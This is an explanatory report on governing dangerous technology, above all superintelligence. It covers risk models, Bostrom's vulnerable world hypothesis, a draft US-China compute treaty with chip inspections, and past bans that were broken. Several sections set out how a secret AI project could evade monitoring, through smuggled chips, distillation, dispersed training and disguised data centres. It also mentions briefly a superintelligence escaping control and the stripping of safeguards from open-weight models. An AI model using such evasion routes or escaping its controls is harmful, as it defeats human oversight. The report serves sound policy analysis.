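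*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this reasoning to engineered plagues. About 180,000 people each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which the paper uses as a rough count of people with the necessary skill. If each had a one-in-a-million chance every year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. With 2,755 actors at the same rate, the figure would be 251 years. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a similar model and gets a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology. The counts have some basis in data, but the chance that a trained biologist would want to do this is a guess, and doubling it would roughly halve the survival time.

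### What the formula leaves out

Real actors do not decide independently, because they read the same research and watch one another. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to look reassuring or alarming. If it looks reassuring, each of twenty actors has a 19% chance of building, and if it looks alarming, each has a 1% chance. Each actor's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one builds drops from 88% to 58%, because the actors now tend to hold back together.

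Governments can also abandon a ban together. If a great power withdrew, the others might feel released from their promises and lose their access to inspections. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of such a collapse within the decade, after which the risk returns to its old level of 88%. The overall risk with the ban is then about 29% instead of 10%, and three-quarters of it comes from a possible collapse. In that case, governments would gain more by keeping the main parties in the agreement than by catching the last small offender.

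If the number of capable actors starts at five but doubles every five years as the technology gets cheaper, the 69 years shrink to about 17, even if no actor becomes more willing. A fixed rule would lose much of its value unless governments tightened it as costs fell.

The formula also treats one success as enough for disaster. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses two examples to show when this is true. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. The first weapon is a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. A terrorist group might destroy part of a city with it, but most cities would probably survive, and the authorities could respond to the attack. The second is a germ that kills billions after a single release, which Bostrom thinks would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

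Where defenders can respond, they reduce the risk just as lower willingness would. If they stop nine out of ten attempts, twenty actors at 10% pose the same danger as twenty at 1%, and the chance of disaster falls from 88% to 18%. But defenders may do well against one kind of attack and badly against another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence once terrorists have advanced AI, because defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

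AI could resemble either of Bostrom's examples. A criminal who uses a stolen model to break into computers does damage that others can detect and repair, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to respond. Defence against such a superintelligence has to come before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, while keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. Under this scheme, a state might start a project but never finish it, so counting everyone willing to start would overstate the risk.

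A single success can also help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if one state finds a reliable way to make AI do what its makers intend and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it. If twenty teams each have a 10% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one does is again 88%. The method helps only if it is found in time and the builders use it.

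### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis assumes that three present conditions continue:

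- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation;
- people and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". He imagines a world where making a nuclear bomb takes only glass, metal and a battery. A government could hardly keep the method secret or remove the materials from circulation, and somebody would eventually use it.

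Persuasion does little in such a case. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Under the formula, if a million people could each end civilisation and one in 100,000 would do so, the chance of disaster is above 99.9%, and halving the number who are willing still leaves it above 99%. Reducing willingness helps much more when there are only a handful of actors, as in the table.

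A technology can also be a black ball because it gives powerful states a strong reason to do something catastrophic. Bostrom's example is a nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives. He notes that a race to superintelligence could be similar if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival. Such cases involve few actors, and the main remedy is an enforceable agreement between them.

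Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy. The lack of a trend is some evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which would not show up in the data beforehand.

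### Whether every possible technology will arrive

Bostrom (2009) makes a broader claim in *The Future of Humanity* that would make any ban look temporary. Under his technological completion conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. Even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, general progress would eventually make it so easy to obtain that a tiny effort would be enough.

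Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, and people might never develop others even though they could. People who obtain a capability also may not use it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*, Bostrom rejects the conclusion that holding back research is therefore futile, because it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also notes that scientists often call cuts to their funding futile because somebody else will do the work, but hardly ever turn down an increase on the same grounds.

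If the chance that somebody builds the technology under a ban stays at 1% a year, somebody will almost certainly build it eventually. But if better enforcement halves that yearly chance every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 14%. A permanent ban can therefore start with imperfect enforcement, but enforcement has to keep improving faster than the technology gets easier to build.

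### Surveillance, and the dangers it creates

If anyone could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing, and probably constant surveillance, could prevent it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

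Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could shelter the person who caused the disaster. Bostrom also argues that governments might need to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, since a dangerous discovery could leave them only days to respond.

Bostrom presents this as one consideration in favour of surveillance, without deciding whether surveillance would be right overall. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. If the wrong people captured a world government, people might never be able to replace it. Even a surveillance system on standby would tempt whoever controlled it. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it, but leaves open how well that would work.

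The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to remove. Bostrom pays little attention to why people want to destroy civilisation, and Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule is an important cause. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. In the formula, surveillance would reduce the number of people able to act but might make the rest more willing. A fictional character is weak evidence for the size of this effect, though oppression plausibly radicalises some people.

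Surveillance also leaves the state that runs it unwatched. A government that could stop every other actor could still build the banned technology itself, and nobody else could prevent it.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could recognise the dangerous ones and avoid them. The map would have to be accurate about technologies nobody has invented yet, and a malicious reader could use it to find the dangerous ones.

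Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. This approach suits any technology that depends on something scarce. As long as building a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor the chips instead of the whole population.

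## What a secret AI project would need, and how it could be detected

Anyone who wanted to build a frontier model in secret would need chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and would have to hide all four. Few organisations have enough of them today. But the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls every year, so a project that satellites could spot now might later fit in a single room.

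### Who could build frontier AI now

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of computing. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
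|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's chips had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its budget for 2025. A secret project could manage with much less compute, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its customers. But it would need more than the final training run uses, because it would also have to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research.

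Epoch AI's best guess is that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. It says five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of them.

Skilled people are scarce too. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement listed 470 contributors, and the paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 listed 199. From lists like these, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them. A few hundred of those are probably critical. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget.

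The five developers in the table can build frontier AI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not far behind. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have enough chips to join them. These dozen or so companies are all under the jurisdiction of two governments. So n, the number of capable actors in the formula for the chance that at least one builds, is about twelve if companies decide for themselves and two if each government controls its own companies.

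### Where the chips come from

A newcomer could not easily make its own chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which only two or three plants are likely to support. Those plants need ASML's machines to print the finest circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy and comes mostly from two or three companies. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments could monitor this chain fairly easily and that a rogue actor would struggle to copy it in secret.

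China is the main exception, because it is building its own supply chain. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that China still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether China's domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, foreign export controls would constrain China much less, and inspectors would need Beijing's consent to monitor Chinese plants.

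### The proposed agreement, step by step

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for controlling AI by controlling chips. It would put the United States and China in charge. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

Each country would first have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. It would give the technical body a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off a chip and then repair it. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could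 stay where they are.

Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre where they are installed. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, and the Council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 operations and the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits compute.

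A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many were public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might prevent large modifications.

Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with only slow cables could serve customers but not train models. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

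The research rules cover work that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against a proven violator. If those failed, they could sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country would give 12 months' notice and surrender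 or disable its large clusters before leaving.

These powers would work much better against other countries than between the two leading ones, the United States and China. Because the Council decides by consensus, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft allows, and an attack on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war.

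### From a compute limit to chips and days

The 10^24 limit can be converted into a number of chips and days. Suppose an H100 runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. It then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, or 8.55 × 10^19 a day. The run therefore takes

10^24 ÷ (8.55 × 10^19) ≈ 11,700 chip-days.

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so 1,000 chips would need about 12 days and 100 chips about 117 days. These times can be compared with the timetable in the treaty's appendix for finding clusters of different sizes.

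| Chips in the cluster | Days to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

Each target falls around or just before the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run begun on the first day. That leaves little margin, and none if a developer starts before the treaty takes effect. The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty's main text. Finding the smallest clusters is expected to take two years under the timetable, but the main text allows 120 days to find every cluster.

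Far more organisations could break this limit than could build a frontier model. Outside the five big American owners, the rest of the world holds about five million H100-equivalents, enough for 5,000 clusters of 1,000. The number of owners with at least 1,000 must be smaller, since some hold far more, but it could still be in the hundreds. Registration matters because it would bring most of these owners under observation.

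### How better methods shrink the project

A 2024 estimate, which Scher and colleagues use, is that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer who wanted to train a model with that much computation today, with 100 days for the final run, would need 11,700 H100s, which would cost about $370 million at 2025 prices. At OpenAI's average power capacity per chip, they would need about 13 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes use. If methods keep improving at the same rate, the number of chips needed to match that model will fall by two-thirds each year.

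| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | Probably good |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | Unclear |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 48 | Poor |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 16 | Too small to need registration |

The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgement that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. After a little over four years, the run would also need fewer than 10^24 operations, so the developer could apply to do it legally. To keep the same level of control, the technical body would have to lower its limits every year and eventually monitor ordinary computers.

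The rate is uncertain in both directions. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. But several important innovations help less in smaller training runs, so a small project might not gain the full factor of three. A developer also needs chips for experiments before the final run.

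Building superintelligence could also require more computation than matching a present-day model. Nobody knows how much, but if it took 10^28 operations with today's methods, a 100-day run would need over a million H100s now, and it would take about ten years, rather than six, for that number to fall to 16.

Limits on research are meant to stop this shrinkage. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the six years in the table would become sixty. Progress would probably slow by less than effort fell, though, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas.

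### Smuggled chips and copied weights

These calculations assume that inspectors know where the chips are, but the records already have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days if they were all in one place. A site that large would be hard to hide, but the same chips could supply dozens of smaller sites.

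An actor with copied weights can skip most of the training. In July 2026, The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported Yoshua Bengio's warning that the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. The draft's limit on modifying existing models is also hard to enforce against small groups, because sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would reach 10^23 operations in about 73 days.

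Distillation doesn't even require a copy of the weights. The White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model from an Anthropic model, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to its own design changes. This kind of copying doesn't pass through customs, so the company that owns the stronger model has to detect and block it.

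Dispersed training splits one run among many small sites, which makes it harder to control because no single site looks important. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. It also bans research into better ways to disperse training, because the whole inspection system depends on large training runs needing large buildings.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

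A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely. From October 2023, US rules barred sellers from sending the most advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules.

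A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them this way. BIS has told some operators that already serve such customers to get permission by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue.

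The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each. That many chips could reach 10^24 operations in around 15 days. The rule therefore restricts a company that needs tens of thousands of chips, but it would not enforce a limit as low as the treaty's.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its major releases usually come about six months apart. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until about the middle of 2027.

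This is a forecast from an unnamed source about a complete cut-off, and BIS will decide on applications case by case. Moonshot is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Still, the forecast gives a rough idea of how export controls can affect a company whose own government doesn't want it to stop. They might double the time it needs for each model but would not end its work.

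### What inspectors can check today

Governments already have some of the tools they would need to enforce a ban. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade about 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, station monitors in them and protect whistleblowers. Consolidating chips in declared facilities, securing model weights and policing research would take significant further work. The measures graded lowest, which have no working prototype, include chips that report their own location or block forbidden work, AI systems that audit developers, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks.

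Inspectors can watch a building they know about, but can't yet rely on the chips inside to report how they are being used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a capable government, and replacing or refitting the existing stock would take longer.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have large electrical substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise one as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so the draft suggests visiting every smelter. For smaller sites, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews and informers.

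Research is harder still to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The treaty would let anyone keep twice that many without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so testing them properly takes more chips, which makes the researcher easier to notice.

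Scher lists 28 measures that could help, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks of their code and of what their models are doing, which could flag forbidden research without showing inspectors the rest of the company's work. It is difficult to prove to a foreign government that these checks cover everything a company is doing.

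Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. If every large training run on declared chips had to use known methods, anyone who made a discovery in secret would need hidden chips to scale it up. If a permitted model performed much better than its declared compute and methods would suggest, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. Neither check would reveal a project run entirely on hidden chips.

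Secret data centres become more dangerous as AI becomes able to do AI research. A hidden project currently needs experts, who may talk, be missed by colleagues or lose their nerve. If AI systems did the research, the project would need only chips and a copy of the model. Scher expects this within several years, and it would weaken the method he considers best.

Scher warns that governments could use monitoring on this scale for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is low for whistleblower channels and high for software that watches researchers' computers.

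### An AI equivalent of the sawn-up bombers

The United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half in view of each other's spy planes, so neither had to trust the other's word. Each gave up weapons it had already paid for, but could see its rival losing the same amount. Ord uses this example to argue against giving up on verification too soon. He says people needed years to think of this method, while many who call an AI agreement unverifiable have spent less than a day on the question.

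In his AI equivalent, each country would give up a million advanced chips. If the chips were H100s, this would remove about an eighth of the world's working total at the end of 2025. But China would probably lose a much larger share of its stock than the United States, since five American companies alone owned 71% of the world's compute. The countries would therefore have to negotiate over what counts as an equal sacrifice.

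Chips are also easier to hide than bombers, because an air force can't hide a large fleet, with its crews and runways, for long without somebody noticing.

Chip factories may be a closer match. They are large, cannot move and take years to replace. Barnett and colleagues judge that a verifiable shutdown of these factories is already technically possible, because a rival could confirm it from satellite images and electricity use. They describe a plan to halt production of new AI chips worldwide while leaving existing chips in service. Those chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink along with the declared one. The shortage would also hurt everyone who uses AI for harmless purposes.

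### What each kind of actor could hide

**A great power** could probably not hide a project on the scale of today's leading companies, but it might hide one with a few thousand chips. It controls its own police and customs, and the draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites. Its rival would depend on spies and defectors to find the project. A great power could also break the treaty openly, using chips it had already declared. If all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could work on a single run, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 16 hours. Inspectors would notice at once, but other governments would have little time to respond. Verification can therefore make cheating riskier for the United States or China, but it can't stop either from abandoning the agreement.

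**A smaller state** is much easier to control at present. It cannot make advanced chips, so it would have to import or smuggle thousands of them and then build a site that satellites could probably detect. The United States and China could cut off its supplies and, if necessary, disable the site. Smaller projects would be harder to control. At the rate of progress assumed above, within two years a 100-day run to match today's 10^26 model would need only about 1,300 chips, which a government could house in an ordinary building.

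**A company** would find it very hard to hide a frontier project from a government that wanted to stop it. The authorities already know who the developers are, where most of their chips are and who works for them. Hundreds of employees would have to keep the secret, even though they would risk prison by doing so and might be rewarded for reporting the project. Small experiments would be easier to conceal, especially outside the office. If the government helped the company, the project would be as hard to detect as any other state project.

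**A small group or an individual** would most likely modify a model whose weights are public, and inspectors would have almost no chance of finding the hardware. The group's capabilities would depend on which weights and methods others had already released. To limit this threat, a government has to act on the developers who publish those weights and methods, because it cannot search every building that might hold 16 chips.

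## What happened when earlier bans were broken

Governments have banned dangerous technologies before, and somebody has usually broken the ban. Soviet laboratories made biological weapons, a Japanese cult made nerve gas, several states built nuclear weapons, Chinese factories used a banned ozone-destroying chemical, and a scientist edited the genes of human embryos. These violations differ greatly in how long they stayed secret, how much harm they did, and how much the ban still limited the technology.

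### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, but the treaty gave nobody the right to check whether the Soviets complied. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to CISSM (2013), a lecture at the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

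After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, using genetic engineering to make germs that could defeat antibiotics and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a long study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. Up to 65,000 people worked on it at dozens of sites, many of them run by a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. At one virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know officially that the work was offensive. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had taken effect but didn't print the two treaty articles that set out what the Soviet Union had promised.

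*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion partly to scientists who wanted support for genetics and could get it by offering the army new weapons. Some defence ministry officials thought germ weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary given the country's growing nuclear arsenal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably argued that the United States had only pretended to end its own in 1969. American agencies had encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". But CISSM notes that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the deception, so its effect is uncertain.

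The first strong evidence of the programme came from an accident in the spring of 1979, when workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Anthrax drifted over the surrounding area. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true figures are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat. When American diplomats pressed for an explanation, Soviet officials accused them of harming the treaty.

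Confirmation came only in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Tens of thousands of people had worked on it, yet he was the first major defector. A closed state can keep a very large workforce quiet for a long time, and plans for an AI agreement that rely on whistleblowers have to allow for that.

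The prospect of inspections had more effect on Soviet leaders than the treaty did. By late 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its stockpiles because it expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring in foreign inspectors. The military repeatedly extended the deadline, and research continued. Britain and the United States kept their complaints private in 1990, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, but Russian officials then obstructed visits to the military laboratories until the inspection effort collapsed.

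The US State Department (2025) judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled". Much of the American evidence is secret, and Russia denies the charge. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain about Russia, because outsiders did not know what three of its military laboratories had been doing since 1992. Inspectors might have settled the question, but the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 after more than six years of negotiation.

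The Biological Weapons Convention did not keep biological weapons from existing, as Ord's 2020 argument would predict, but it may have kept most countries from building them. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) points out that only Syria has recently claimed to possess any, and that scientists cannot admit to working on them. He thinks this has probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs.

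Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, are more doubtful about how much credit the treaties deserve. They call the 1925 ban on use a qualified success at best, and suggest that deterrence, technical limits and practical drawbacks may also explain why nobody has used biological weapons on a mass scale. Heat and shock kill many germs, and an attacker may wait days or weeks for any effect. The United States had also given up its programme before the 1972 treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision.

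### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and wanted to help bring it about. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists. Japan had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but no Japanese law specifically forbade making the nerve gas sarin until April 1995, and the worldwide ban on chemical weapons took effect only in 1997.

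The cult tried biological weapons first. Between 1990 and 1993 its members sprayed what they hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, without any known deaths. Later tests showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult's later attacks used sarin, a chemical weapon. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people, and in March 1995 they punctured bags of it on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 and injuring more than 6,000.

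In late 1994 the police found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's main compound, which was evidence of a weapons programme. They were preparing a raid, which the cult hoped to disrupt, but did not carry it out until two days after the subway attack and nine months after Matsumoto.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that the cult's failure with biological weapons, despite its money, motivation and dedicated staff, suggests that they are much harder to make than many people claim. Danzig, presenting *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But Fox News' *Study*, also covering this research, describes the cult as often bumbling and credits its success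 with sarin to persistence and luck. A group that has several years and no interference can make many mistakes and still succeed.

Law did little to stop Aum. The group's lack of practical skill did more, but that protection can disappear even if the law stays the same. Grunden and Tuovinen expect AI to help people design new biological agents. Aum failed at the laboratory work rather than the design, so AI would remove this obstacle only if it could also guide people through that work.

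### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

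Four countries have nuclear weapons besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Only North Korea had joined the treaty, in 1985, so the others did not violate it. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors found the discrepancy. Other governments used negotiation, aid and sanctions in the meantime, but none was willing to fight a war to stop it, which limited the value of detecting the violation early.

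Iraq deceived the inspectors for longer. They visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s but discovered the extent of its work elsewhere only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had not declared. The US State Department still considers Syria in violation, and inspectors were taking samples at related sites as late as 2024. Libya bought equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, then gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

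More countries have abandoned nuclear weapons, or plans for them, than have kept them. By one count, between 31 and 38 countries considered or began a programme. Ten of them built their own weapons, and the other 21 to 28 stopped before that. South Africa, the only one of the ten to give up its weapons, built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996.

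The treaty only partly explains this. Some of these countries had barely started, and others had American protection that they didn't want to lose. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States pressed them to. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions, although both worked better because bomb fuel is scarce and hard to make. He notes that governments failed to keep the basic science secret, but could still restrict materials, processes and key components.

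Trager adds that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the most powerful states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, which gave them a reason to police everyone else. The treaty was much better at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than at reducing those five countries' arsenals.

### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in refrigerators and to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out CFC-11 and similar gases, and almost all production was supposed to end by 2010.

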